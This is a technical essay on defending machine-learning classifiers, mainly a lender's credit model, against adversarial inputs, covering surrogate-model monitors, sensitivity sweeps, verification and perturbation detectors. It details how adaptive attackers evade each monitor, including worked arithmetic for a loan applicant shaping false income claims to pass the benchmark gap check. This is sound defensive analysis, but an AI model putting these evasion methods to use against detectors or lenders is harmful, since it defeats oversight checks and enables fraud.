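Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models*, came closer to Hall's proposal by checking an image network against simple models, including logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines. They trained the simple models to imitate the network's predictions, not on the true labels. They tried three alarm rules:

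- *Prediction deviation* raises an alarm when the simple model and the network choose different classes.
- *Distance deviation* adds up the differences between the two models' probabilities for each class, which gives a number from 0 to 2, and raises an alarm when the total is too large.
- *Confidence drop* ignores the network's output and raises an alarm when the simple model is not confident enough in its own prediction.

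The researchers combined several simple models for each rule and chose the combination that worked best on a sample of attacks. For the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, simple models that used raw pixels were too inaccurate, so the researchers gave them the network's internal activity instead. This makes the simple models less independent of the network, because an attack on the network also changes their input.

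Unlike most researchers in this area, Feldsar and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew about the monitor. This grey-box attacker had full access to the network and knew which simple models the defender used and how to train them, but didn't have the fitted models or their training data. The attacker trained copies of the simple models on a similar dataset, such as handwritten characters in place of the original digits.

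Decision trees have no useful gradients, so the attack used particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidate images moves step by step towards the best ones found so far. The attack rewarded candidates that lowered the network's confidence in the right class and kept the copied monitor's alarm score low. It stopped when a candidate fooled both the network and the copied monitor. The researchers then checked whether the real monitor caught the image.

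They ran the adaptive attack on 100 test images per dataset. The table compares the results with detection rates for ordinary attacks, at false alarm rates of 2% to 7%. Queries are the average number of times the attack had to evaluate a candidate.

| Dataset and alarm rule | Ordinary attacks detected | Adaptive attacks detected | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, prediction deviation | 91% | 74% | 425 |
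| Digits, distance deviation | 92% | 17% | 1,181 |
| Digits, confidence drop | 89% | 89% | 10,000 |
| Photographs, prediction deviation | 76% | 69% | 2,568 |
| Photographs, distance deviation | 88% | 51% | 439 |
| Photographs, confidence drop | 82% | 72% | 2,156 |

Without a monitor, the attack needed only 51 queries for a digit and 174 for a photograph. The monitor therefore slowed the attack, but running a few thousand evaluations on one's own copy of a model takes little compute.

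Distance deviation did worst because its thresholds were too loose. On digits they averaged 0.85, and two models can differ by less than that while choosing different classes. If one gives 70% to a 3 and 30% to an 8, and the other gives the reverse, the total difference is 0.8. When Feldsar and colleagues instead checked whether the models chose different classes for the same altered digits, detection rose from 17% to 80%. As they acknowledge, this overstates the benefit of switching rules, because an attacker who expected the new rule would have kept searching until both models chose the same class.

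Confidence drop looks best, with no loss on digits. This is partly because its standard is very strict. The simple models had to be 99.97% confident on average, and on the adaptive examples the least confident one averaged only 41%. But the average of almost exactly 10,000 queries suggests that most searches hit a query limit. If so, the 89% partly reflects attacks that the researchers cut short.

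The rule also suits digits much better than loans. Nearly every digit is clearly one number or another, but a model can seldom predict with 99.97% confidence that a borrower will repay. A lender that referred every applicant with an uncertain benchmark prediction would in effect be using the benchmark to make its lending decisions.

A full white-box attacker would have the real simple models and their thresholds. In the grey-box test, some detections occurred because images that got past the attacker's copy failed against the original. A white-box attacker could test every candidate on the real monitor and submit only those that passed. Success would then depend on how often the search finds such an input within its budget, which Feldsar and colleagues did not measure. The attacker could also use the gradients of the logistic regression, and of smooth approximations to the trees, instead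 of searching blindly.

They argue that a defender may reasonably keep the fitted monitor secret, which is fair for a company that never reveals its alarm scores. Secrecy protects less when the monitor is a logistic regression on standard credit fields, because attacks transferred well between logistic regressions in 2016.

Using more than two models could help. Steinberg and Munro trained detectors on the internal activity of varying numbers of image networks, and in many tests detection improved as they added networks. Their attacks targeted only one network and didn't try to avoid the detector, so the experiment doesn't show how much harder the extra networks would make an adaptive attack.

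### How far apart the two estimates can be

For the lender, an attacker doesn't need to fool the benchmark model completely. The alarm sounds when the complex model approves, the benchmark refuses, and the log-odds gap exceeds 2.0. An estimated risk of 5% corresponds to odds of default of 0.05/0.95, or 0.0526. A gap of 2.0 in log-odds multiplies the odds by $e^{2}$, or 7.39, so the highest benchmark estimate that passes is

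$$q = \frac{0.0526 \times 7.39}{1 + 0.0526 \times 7.39} = 0.28$$

If the benchmark is right about an applicant it puts at 28%, the risk is more than five times the lender's limit.

Take the applicant whom the monitor flagged with estimates of 4% and 31%. Raising the complex model's estimate to 5% narrows the gap from 2.38 to 2.14, which still triggers an alarm. Suppose that in the logistic regression, each extra 10,000 of reported income lowers the log-odds of default by 0.15. Claiming another 10,000 then lowers the benchmark's estimate from 31% to 27.9%. If the complex model's estimate stays at 5%, the gap falls to just under 2.0 and the application passes.

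An attacker who knows the benchmark's weights can calculate exactly how much each lie will lower the benchmark's estimate. The harder part is still finding a change that lowers the complex model's estimate to 5%.

With the monitor in place, the attacker also does best to lower the complex model's estimate only as far as the limit. Pushing it far below the limit makes the attack more likely to transfer to the benchmark, as in Steinberg and Munro's experiment, but it also widens the gap between the two models if the benchmark's estimate doesn't fall too. If the complex model gives 1%, the benchmark can give no more than 6.9% without triggering the monitor.

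Lowering the threshold leaves the attacker less room:

| Gap threshold | Highest benchmark estimate that passes when the complex model gives 5% |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 28% |
| 1.5 | 19% |
| 1.0 | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 8% |
| 0 | 5% |

But the same limits apply to honest applicants. With a threshold of 0.5, an applicant whose risk the complex model correctly puts at 5% raises an alarm if the benchmark puts it at 9%. With a threshold of zero, the lender automatically approves nobody whom the benchmark would reject, so it loses the extra approvals that Zhao and Cochran found in their simulation. The complex model can still reject people whom the benchmark would accept.

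A loose threshold still has some value. To get a loan for an applicant to whom the benchmark gives a 60% chance of default, the attacker has to cut the benchmark's odds of default by almost three-quarters, from 1.5 to 0.39. That probably takes several substantial lies, any of which an underwriter might notice. Among applicants who attack only the complex model, the comparison keeps out the worst risks but lets through many moderately bad ones.

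### When the input itself is false

Suppose an applicant who earns 24,000 reports an income of 60,000. The complex model's estimate of default risk might fall from 12% to 4%, and the benchmark's from 11% to 4.6%. The gap between them, measured in log-odds, grows only from 0.10 to 0.15, and both models approve the application.

The error is in the application form, and both models score the form correctly as written. People who really earn 60,000 and match the rest of the form do default less often, and both models learned this from the same kind of past loans. Adding a third or fourth benchmark that scores the same form therefore wouldn't help. Comparing models is more likely to catch attacks that exploit an oddity of one model, such as a cluster of cut-offs at 40,000.

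A lender can limit such oddities by making the complex model monotonic, so that its estimate can move in only one direction as a given field increases. For example, the lender might require that more missed payments never lower the estimated risk and that a higher income never raises it. Common software for boosted trees can enforce such rules during training. A logistic regression without added curves or combinations of fields is automatically monotonic, because each field has a single weight with a fixed sign.

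A monotonic model gives a real guarantee against an attacker who can change fields only in the unfavourable direction. Suppose the estimate $f$ never falls when any field increases. Then

$$x'_j \ge x_j \ \text{for every field } j \quad \Rightarrow \quad f(x') \ge f(x)$$

One can check this by changing the fields one at a time, since no single change can lower the estimate. The guarantee does not depend on an alarm threshold, and it holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model.

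Malware detection is a natural use for a model whose score can only rise as it finds more features in a file. An attacker can easily pad malware with harmless code, but can't remove the harmful part without defeating its purpose. With such a model, padding can't lower the score. This guarantee fails if the attacker can hide or rewrite the features that gave the file away. The model also can't treat any feature as a sign that a file is harmless, so it ignores evidence that might have cleared ordinary files.

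Loan applicants who lie overstate their income and leave out debts, and a monotonic model guarantees that these lies will never raise their estimated risk. The model also doesn't limit how much the estimate can change. Raising a reported income from 39,900 to 40,100 could still cross several cut-offs and halve the estimated risk, which a monotonic model allows because the estimate goes down as income rises.

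The guarantee is useful to a lender when another check blocks lies that would help the applicant. If payroll records set a ceiling on the income an applicant can claim, the applicant can only understate it, which doesn't help under a monotonic model. The same applies to missed payments if the credit file comes straight from an agency and the applicant can't remove any. For fields with no natural direction, such as the weekday of the application, the simplest solution is to leave them out of the model.

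## Sensitivity sweeps before a model is deployed

Anomaly detectors and benchmark models check applications as they arrive. In a sensitivity sweep, the lender searches its own complex model for weak points before deploying it. Hall warns in an O'Reilly article that a determined attacker can use the same tools to learn more about a complicated model than the team that built it knows. But the lender starts with an advantage, because it can score millions of made-up applications and read the cut-offs in its trees directly.

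The made-up loan model below has a weak point that appears only when two fields change together. The model starts from log-odds of −2.44 and adds the outputs of three trees:

- The first tree subtracts 0.03 if the applicant has been in the same job for at least 24 months.
- The second subtracts 0.04 if the loan is under 10,000.
- The third subtracts 1.2 if both conditions hold.

| Months in job | Loan requested | Log-odds | Estimated risk | Decision at the 5% limit |
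|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 10,000 | −2.44 | 8.0% | Refuse |
| 24 | 10,000 | −2.47 | 7.8% | Refuse |
| 23 | 9,900 | −2.48 | 7.7% | Refuse |
| 24 | 9,900 | −3.71 | 2.4% | Approve |

Either change alone lowers the estimate by 0.3 percentage points at most. Together they lower it by 5.6 points and win the loan.

### Varying one input at a time

The simplest sweep needs one starting application and a list of values to try in each field. It changes one field at a time, scores the changed application, and then restores the field. The lender can sort the resulting changes in score by size.

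This sweep finds drops of 0.2 and 0.3 points when it starts from the first row of the table, so both fields look harmless. When it starts from the third row, it finds a drop of 5.3 points as the months in the job go from 23 to 24. The lender therefore has to repeat the sweep from many different applications, and it will still miss combinations that are not close to any of them.

The values tested in a sweep also need to be chosen carefully. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) looked for narrow ranges in which a model's output jumps one way and then back again as a single input rises. They illustrate this with an admissions model that rejects grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts 8.65. They found such glitches in almost every model they examined. In a breast cancer model, the estimated likelihood of malignancy dropped sharply and recovered within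 a tiny range of one cell-shape measurement. Three oncologists confirmed that this was an anomaly.

Ten evenly spaced values would usually miss a range that narrow. With a tree model, the lender can instead test one value between each pair of neighbouring cut-offs and one beyond each end, because the output can change only at a cut-off. A field with 30 cut-offs needs 31 values, and the sweep is then exact for that one application and field.

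### The cost of trying combinations

Testing every combination would ensure that none is missed. For a model with 20 fields and 10 values per field, the number of scores grows as follows.

| Sweep | Calculation | Scores needed |
|---|---|---|
| One field at a time | 20 × 10 | 200 |
| All pairs of fields | 190 × 10² | 19,000 |
| All groups of three | 1,140 × 10³ | 1.14 million |
| All combinations | 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ |

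The first three rows are for a single starting application. At 100,000 scores a second, the lender could sweep all pairs for 1,000 applications in about three minutes, but trying every combination would take about 32 million years.

A pair sweep would find the weakness in the made-up model, but it can miss one that appears only when three fields change together. A tree six levels deep can test six fields along one branch. If the lender limits its trees to two levels, no branch tests more than two fields, and the log-odds are a sum of terms that each depend on at most two fields. The lender can then use the pair sweep's results to calculate the effect of any larger combination of the tested values on that application. Limiting the trees this way would probably make the model somewhat less accurate.

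### Drawing a curve for each applicant

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed individual conditional expectation curves, which repeat the one-field sweep for many real records and draw a line for each. The lender supplies a sample of past applications and a field to vary. Each line shows how one applicant's estimate would change if only that field were different. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) explains that the average of these lines is an older tool called a partial dependence plot.

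The average can hide a sharp change in a few applicants' lines, which is what the lender is looking for. Suppose 100 applicants to the made-up model have been in their jobs for 23 months, and 95 want to borrow 10,000 while five want 9,900. When the months rise to 24, 95 lines fall by 0.2 points and five fall by 5.3. The average falls by about half a point, which looks unremarkable.

If a model adds up a separate contribution from each field, all the lines on the log-odds scale are parallel. If the lines aren't parallel, the field being varied interacts with another field, and plotting pairs of fields can help identify which one.

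Testing 10 values in each of 20 fields for 1,000 applicants takes 200,000 scores and produces 20 charts with 1,000 lines each. Nobody will reliably spot five odd lines among 1,000, so the lender should have software list the steepest drops. Each curve varies one field and keeps the others at the applicant's real values, so the curves may miss a combination that an attacker reaches by changing four fields at once.

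### Sampling combinations and dividing up the variance

Random sampling can reach such combinations. The lender specifies a range or distribution for each field, draws thousands of made-up applications and scores them. Sobol indices then divide the variance of the estimates among the fields. If $Y$ is the estimate, $X_i$ is one field and $X_{-i}$ is all the others, the two main indices are

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(E[Y \mid X_i]\bigr)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad T_i = \frac{E\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{-i})\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

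The first-order index $S_i$ is the share of the variance that the field explains alone. The total index $T_i$ also includes the share that the field explains jointly with other fields, so a large gap between the two indicates interactions.

If the four rows of the made-up model are equally common, each field alone explains slightly more than a third of the variance in estimated risk. The interaction explains the remaining 29%. The total indices are 64% for months in the job and 66% for the loan amount, so both fields now appear to matter.

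To estimate the indices, the lender can draw two sets of $n$ random applications. For each field, it makes a copy of the first set in which only that field's values come from the second set. With 20 fields and $n$ at 1,000, the model has to score 22,000 applications. Each copied application differs from its original in one field, so the lender can also investigate the pairs whose scores differ most.

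The indices are much less useful for finding rare weaknesses. Suppose that a drop of 5.6 points affects one application in 1,000, and that estimates otherwise have a standard deviation of 5 points. The drop accounts for about 0.1% of the variance, so an analyst would ignore it, even though an attacker needs it to happen only once.

Random draws may also miss the weak region. If that region makes up one ten-thousandth of the sampled space, 10,000 draws have a 37% chance of missing it, and the lender needs about 30,000 for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. Standard Sobol indices also treat the fields as independent, but real loan fields depend on one another, so many of the draws will break an integrity constraint.

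### Searching for the worst case

In a directed search, the lender acts as the attacker and uses each score to choose the next application to try. A tutorial by RBC Borealis, the research institute of the Royal Bank of Canada, runs projected gradient descent on a boosted-tree model, estimating slopes from the scores of slightly different inputs. Those inputs must differ enough to cross some of the trees' cut-offs, or every slope is zero. The tutorial repeats the search with a smaller limit on the size of the change after a success and a larger one after a failure, to narrow down the smallest change that works.

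For loan records, the number of changed fields may matter more than the size of each change. *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (Mathov, Levy and colleagues, 2020) argues that attackers on tabular data want to alter as few fields as possible. The paper's attack also avoids improbable combinations of values. It searches for changes using a surrogate neural network and relies on the results transferring to the real model.

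The output is a complete altered application that an underwriter can read and judge, which makes this the most useful of the four methods for showing that a model has a problem. But a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model is safe. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, compared a query-based attack with an exact calculation on a boosted-tree model that detects spam web pages. With every field scaled from 0 to 1, the smallest harmful change found by the attack averaged 0.027, while the exact calculation gave a true average of 0.00076, about 35 times smaller.

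### Turning findings into screening rules

The lender could follow Hall's advice by screening live data for the weakness in the made-up model. It could send an application to an underwriter if the complex model approves it and the applicant reports 24 to 26 months in the job and asks for between 9,500 and 9,999. The rule covers a narrow band on the favourable side of the two cut-offs because an attacker has little reason to lie more than necessary.

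Honest applicants also fall into that band, so the lender should run each rule on past applications to see how many it would have flagged. Even if each rule flags only 0.3% of honest applicants, 50 such rules could together flag as many as 15%. The rules also go out of date whenever the lender retrains the model, because the cut-offs move.

More seriously, the lender has to list every weak point, because an attacker needs only one that is missing. Suppose a model has 1,000 weak points and the sweep finds 900. An attacker who finds ten at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one that the lender missed. An attacker who knows the rules can search only outside them, so the list offers no protection against that attacker. The rules should work better than in this example against less informed attackers, because both sides probably find the easiest weak points first. A perturbation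 test alters each live application as it arrives, so it doesn't need a list.

### Proving that no harmful change exists

Formal verification can determine whether a harmful change exists when sampling hasn't found one. Given a model, an application and a perturbation budget, a verifier either finds a harmful change within the budget or proves that there isn't one.

Chen and colleagues' method represents each leaf of a tree as a box, which is the set of ranges, one per field, that an application's values must fall within to reach that leaf. The verifier first discards every leaf that the applicant can't reach within the budget. It then looks for sets of leaves, one from each tree, whose boxes all overlap, because a single application can reach every leaf in a set only if its values fall within all of their boxes. Adding up the leaf values in each set gives every score the applicant could obtain.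 If none of them crosses the approval limit, no harmful change exists within the budget.

In the made-up model, the 5% limit corresponds to log-odds of −2.94. Suppose the first applicant, who has been in the job for 23 months and wants to borrow 10,000, can overstate that time by one month but can't change the loan amount. The leaf worth −1.2 is out of reach, so the lowest possible score is −2.47. This is above the limit, which proves that the applicant can't get the loan this way. If the applicant can also lower the request by 100, a single application can reach all three favourable leaves, the score falls to −3.71, and the verifier returns the fourth row of the table as a harmful change.

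A model with hundreds of trees has far too many sets of leaves to check. A quicker method adds up the most harmful reachable leaf in each tree, even if no single input could reach all of those leaves. If that exaggerated total doesn't change the decision, the application is safe. Otherwise, the verifier merges trees in small groups, drops the impossible combinations and tries again. On a model trained on particle-physics data, exact verification took 68 minutes per case. Chen and colleagues' faster method took 1.3 seconds and guaranteed a safe distance 79% as large as the true one.

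That kind of proof covers one application at a time. In *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) checked more broadly whether any two possible inputs that differ only in a chosen field get confident, opposite decisions. They represent each cut-off as a yes-or-no variable, such as "income is below 40,000", and write the trees as constraints on those variables. A solver then searches for such a pair, with one input scoring well above the decision boundary and the other well below it.

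A pair of this kind may describe people who would never apply. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) therefore restricts the search to inputs close to the training data. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many regions of the input space are sensitive, where a region is a set of inputs that fall between the same cut-offs. It suggests that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. This measure needs care because it gives a region with no applicants the same weight as one with thousands.

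| Work | What the tool looks for | Scale reached |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and colleagues | A field that can flip a confident decision | 200 trees of depth 6 in 16 seconds on average; for 100 trees of depth 8, some fields took over an hour |
| Chandra and colleagues | A glitch anywhere in the model | 1,000 trees of depth 8, mostly within about 1.5 hours |
| Varshney and colleagues | A sensitive pair close to real data | 800 trees of depth 8 |
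| Naik and colleagues | The number of sensitive regions | 1,552 of 3,194 problems, with up to 100 trees of depth 6 and 30 minutes each |

Some of these tools can handle a lender's model with several hundred trees, but the results in the table are not guarantees. Varshney and colleagues proved that the sensitivity problem is NP-hard even when each tree makes only one split, so no known method is fast on every model. In experiments that included German credit records and fraud data, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, found that verification time rose steeply with the depth and number of trees.

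Attacks can be especially hard to rule out when the attacker can change a few fields by any amount, as a loan applicant might. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) gave an exact verifier 10 seconds per case to rule out such attacks on an ordinary boosted-tree spam model. The verifier timed out on more than 90% of cases.

A proof also applies only to the budget it was run with. Proving that no applicant can gain a loan by overstating income by 500 does not rule out gaining one by overstating it by 30,000. With a budget that large, the verifier will find many harmful changes, most of them because people with higher incomes really do default less.

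### When to repair the model

Some large swings are legitimate, and the training data can help identify them. Chandra and colleagues searched near 2,200 sampled inputs to one model and found 258 places where a small change flipped the decision. In 35, nearby training cases also had different outcomes, so the flip may reflect a real boundary. In 137, the nearby cases all had the same outcome, and the remaining 86 had too little data to tell. For another model, 389 of 392 flips matched a difference in the training data.

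If the data support a swing, the lender should probably keep the model and check the fields involved, for example by asking for proof of employment. A screening rule is a reasonable way to choose whom to ask. If the data don't support the swing, repairing the model is better than screening, because a repair can also remove similar weak points that the sweep missed. A screening rule still makes sense as a stopgap when the lender can't replace its model quickly.

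The right repair depends on the finding:

- If the estimate moves up and down as a field with a natural direction increases, a monotonic constraint removes the glitch and every other one in that field.
- If the swing comes from a field that is easy to fake and adds little accuracy, the lender can drop the field.
- If the sweep finds many unrelated swings, the model is probably too complicated for its data. Naik and colleagues confirmed that regularisation, which penalises complexity during training, reduces the number of sensitive regions.
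- If small changes flip many decisions, the lender can retrain with a method that chooses each split for its worst-case performance. In Chen and colleagues' tests, this made the smallest harmful change about 20 times larger for the spam model, but only 1.2 times larger for another.

A lender can also train a model that is easy to verify. Calzavara and colleagues kept each field's cut-offs in different trees far enough apart that a small change to the field could affect only one tree. This did not reduce accuracy when the attacker could change each field only slightly. When the attacker could rewrite up to three fields completely, a similar restriction lowered accuracy on the spam data from 99% to 96%, but the verifier could prove that the model classified 79% of pages correctly whatever the attacker did to those fields. Checking 500 pages took 2 seconds, compared with 902 seconds for an ordinary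 model of the same size.

Any retraining moves the cut-offs and may create new weak points, so the lender has to repeat the sweep on the repaired model before deploying it.

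## Testing each input by perturbing it

A perturbation test scores an input, changes it slightly and scores it again. If the prediction changes too much, the test raises an alarm. Unlike a comparison with a benchmark model, it needs only one model.

Perturbing an input can reveal an attack because many attacks leave the input close to a decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. An attacker with a small budget often stops soon after crossing the boundary, so a further small change may push the input back. For the applicant who reports an income of 40,100 instead of 39,900, lowering the reported figure by 200 might raise the estimated risk from 4% back to 8%, while the same change would make no difference to most applicants.

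### Feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing* proposes changing an image by removing detail that the classifier shouldn't need. One method rounds each colour value to a coarser scale. With 16 levels instead of 256, values of 100 and 102 both become 102, so a small attack on that pixel disappears. Another method smooths each pixel using its neighbours. If $f(x)$ is the list of class probabilities and $t_1, t_2, \dots$ are the squeezing methods, the alarm score is

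$$s(x) = \max_j \lVert f(x) - f(t_j(x)) \rVert_1$$

The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. If an image scores 90% dog and 10% cat before squeezing, and 30% dog and 70% cat afterwards, the alarm score is 1.2 out of a possible 2.

This detector caught 98% of adversarial examples on digits and 85% on two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. The eleven kinds of attack tested were designed without the detector in mind. The developers left robustness against an adaptive attacker largely to future work, and it turned out to be poor. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports evading the detector with minimal visual distortion by making existing attacks stronger.

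Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, attacked the detector directly, using smooth approximations of steps such as rounding. On ImageNet, feature squeezing then caught at most 0.3% of the attacked images, even at a false alarm rate of 20%, so an ordinary image was far more likely to raise an alarm than an attacked one. The test was harsh, because the attacker could change each pixel value by up to a tenth of its range, which is often visible.

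### Adding random noise

Random noise is a more general kind of change. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) measured how it affects a network's logits, the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the log-odds of one class against the other.

Let $y$ be the class the network predicts, $z$ another class and $\eta$ the noise. The noise moves the log-odds towards $z$ by

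$$g_{y,z}(x,\eta) = \bigl[f_z(x+\eta) - f_y(x+\eta)\bigr] - \bigl[f_z(x) - f_y(x)\bigr]$$

where $f$ now stands for the logits. The detector averages this over many draws of noise and compares the result with the mean $m_{y,z}$ and standard deviation $d_{y,z}$ for ordinary images:

$$s(x) = \max_{z \ne y} \left[ \frac{E_\eta[g_{y,z}(x,\eta)] - m_{y,z}}{d_{y,z}} - \tau_{y,z} \right]$$

The detector raises an alarm when $s(x)$ is zero or more. Each pair of classes has its own threshold $\tau_{y,z}$, because a network confuses cats with dogs more easily than cats with lorries.

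Suppose the network labels an image a cat, with logits of 9 for cat and 6 for dog, and adding noise to the image changes the average logits to 7 and 6.5. The network still favours cat, but the log-odds have moved 2.5 towards dog. If the log-odds for ordinary cat pictures move 0.5 towards dog on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, this image's shift is four standard deviations above the mean.

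On CIFAR-10, the test caught 99.1% of attacks on the best of three networks, with a false alarm rate of 0.2%. On five ImageNet networks it caught at least 99.6%, with false alarm rates below 2%. It could also usually recover the right label, because the class that gains most from the noise tends to be the original one.

In their measurements, the average distance to the nearest boundary was 0.37 for attacked images and 0.27 for ordinary ones, which doesn't support the simplest explanation, that attacked images sit unusually close to a boundary. Attacked images could instead be distinguished by the direction in which noise moved them. An attacked image was roughly 13 times closer to its own original than to any other image in the dataset, so adding noise raised the probability of the original class the most. The original class typically still did not become the most likely one, so noise only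 partly undid the attack.

Roth and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew about the test and averaged the attack over 100 noisy copies of each image. The detection rate on the best network fell to 71.4%, with a false alarm rate of 4.5%. They took this as evidence that the test still worked against such an attacker.

### Testing the explanation as well as the prediction

A feature attribution is a number for each input that estimates how much it contributed to the prediction. ML-LOO, a detector built on attributions, can calculate them by leaving out one feature at a time. If $x_{-i}$ is the image with feature $i$ blanked out and $c$ is the predicted class, the attribution and the basic alarm score are

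$$\phi_i(x) = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{-i}), \qquad s(x) = Q_{75}(\phi) - Q_{25}(\phi)$$

The score is the interquartile range of the attributions, the gap between their 75th and 25th percentiles. It tends to be wider for attacked images.

The full version of ML-LOO trains detectors on examples of attacks and uses attributions from the network's inner layers. Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, tested a simpler version that needs no attack examples and calculates attributions from gradients. Its average AUC was 0.90 on digits, but only 0.51 and 0.61 on two CIFAR-10 networks. The full method may perform better than these figures indicate.

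Their own detector, PASA, adds noise once and measures how much both the logits $Z$ and the attributions change:

$$\delta_1 = \lVert Z(x+\eta) - Z(x) \rVert_1, \qquad \delta_2 = \lVert \mathrm{IG}(x+\eta) - \mathrm{IG}(x) \rVert_1$$

$\mathrm{IG}$ stands for integrated gradients. This method moves in a straight line from a blank baseline image $u$ to the real one and adds up the slope of the output $F$ for each pixel along the way:

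$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - u_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(u + \alpha(x-u)\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

PASA had an average AUC of 0.93 and 0.80 on the two CIFAR-10 networks, and 0.87 and 0.79 on two ImageNet networks. These averages include attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 64/255, a quarter of the full range. On the CIFAR-10 network with the 0.93 average, projected gradient descent with a more usual limit of 8/255 was much harder to detect, and PASA caught 25% of those attacks with its threshold set for 5% false alarms.

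Noise changed the logits of attacked images more than those of ordinary images on digits, but less on CIFAR-10, because the attack had pushed the CIFAR-10 images well past the decision boundary. A monitor that flags unstable predictions would then flag the wrong images. Feature squeezing failed in this way in the same experiments. Its AUC against projected gradient descent on one CIFAR-10 network was between 0.13 and 0.25, although the attacker had not tried to evade it.

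Bhusal and colleagues also attacked PASA with full knowledge of how it works, which lowered its AUC from 0.98 to 0.69. They call the lower figure competitive and point out that the attack took 28 seconds per image instead of a fraction of a second, but 28 seconds is not much of an obstacle. The attack was also poorly designed, because it tried to fool the classifier while keeping the logits close to those of the original image. Those logits favour the correct class, so the two aims conflict. An attacker would do better to match the logits of an ordinary image from the wrong class.

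### Copying how ordinary images react

Tramèr and colleagues used that approach against Roth and colleagues' test. They first worked out why standard attacks were easy to catch. Some attacks make the smallest change that succeeds, which leaves the image close to a decision boundary, where noise easily changes the prediction. Others keep increasing the network's confidence in the wrong class until it is abnormally high, so even a modest loss of confidence under noise looks large. Averaging the attack over noisy copies fixes the first problem but not the second.

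An attacker can avoid both by making an adversarial image whose logits match those of an ordinary image. The test caught only 17% of the images that Tramèr and colleagues made this way, or 10% when it combined ten kinds of noise. When they also matched the logits under noise, the test caught none, and the attack still fooled the classifier every time.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently developed a very similar attack. They calculated the average logits of each class, $h_t$, and the average under noise, $h'_t$. To make an image pass as class $t$, the attack minimises

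$$\alpha \lVert f(x') - h_t \rVert_2 + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert f(x'+\eta) - h'_t \rVert_2$$

with $\alpha$ set to 0.25. The first term makes the image look like class $t$ to the network, and the second makes it react to noise as that class does. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and 50 steps.

They also tried to fix the test by replacing its formula with a small neural network that receives the logits with and without noise. When the new attack evaded this network too, they retrained the network on examples of that attack. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false alarm rate.

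| Detector | Earlier attack | Attack aimed at the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues' test | 99.9% | 2.2% |
| Neural network in place of the formula | 100% | 1.6% |
| Network retrained on the new attack | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| Network retrained over 25 rounds of attack | 83.1% | 2.9% |

The earlier attack is a standard one by Carlini and Wagner for the first two detectors and the logit-copying attack for the retrained networks. In every row, the attack aimed at the detector raised fewer alarms than ordinary images did.

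Here, Roth and colleagues' test still caught 49% of the images made by the attack they had expected, which only averages over noise. A better choice of what to minimise lowered that to 2% without any extra knowledge of the system.

The last row is the strongest evidence against this kind of monitor. The defender had 25 chances to learn from attacks on the current detector, and the attacker still defeated the final version with one more search. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that a detector can't reliably distinguish attacked images from ordinary ones by their logits. Their conclusion is a little strong, because their experiments cover only one network and one dataset. Tramèr and colleagues note that copying another class's logits is harder when the classifier has been adversarially trained, but they don't determine how well the test would work on such a classifier.

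### Requiring an input to be neither too stable nor too unstable

Yu and colleagues accepted that an attacker could make an image stable under noise, so they looked for a second test that such an image would fail. Random noise rarely changes the label of an ordinary photograph, but a deliberate attack can change it with a tiny adjustment. An image pushed deep into the wrong class to survive noise should be unusually hard to attack again.

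Their detector therefore attacks every input it receives. It measures

$$\Delta(x) = \lVert f(x) - f(x+\eta) \rVert_1, \qquad K(x) = \text{steps needed to change the label}$$

and raises an alarm if either is too large. It counts steps both towards one chosen class and towards any other class.

The detector caught about 98% of attacks on ImageNet at a 5% false alarm rate when attackers didn't know about it and had a perturbation budget of 0.03. When attackers did know about it and had a budget of 0.1, its worst detection rate was 49% at a 20% false alarm rate, or 26% at 10%. This was much better than feature squeezing, but the detector would still be hard to use in practice. At the 20% false alarm rate, a lender with 1,000 honest applications a day would have 200 false alarms to deal with and would still miss about half the attacks. The detector also took about five seconds to check each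 ordinary image.

Even those figures depended on a weak attack. It minimised a sum of four terms, one for fooling the classifier and three for passing the tests, and only the first had an adjustable weight. The developers saw that the attack did worse on one test as it did better on the other, and concluded that an attacker could not pass both.

But ordinary images of every class pass both tests, so a wrong label doesn't rule out passing them. Tramèr and colleagues found suitable images with a simple search. They first made an adversarial example $x'$ that the network classified wrongly with high confidence, then looked along the line between it and the original:

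$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)\,x$$

Near $x'$, the image is stable under noise but too far from a boundary, and moving it closer makes it easy to attack again but unstable. The search repeatedly halves the interval, moving towards the boundary when an attack takes too many steps and away from it when noise changes the prediction too much. If an image fails both tests, the search starts again from another adversarial example. Often, a point in between passed both tests.

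The detector was weak partly because its code for counting steps left out the sign step, as did the developers' test attack. This made the step count a poor measure of distance to the boundary. Including the sign step would probably have improved the detector, but it wouldn't have fixed the basic problem that both measurements can take ordinary values for a misclassified image.

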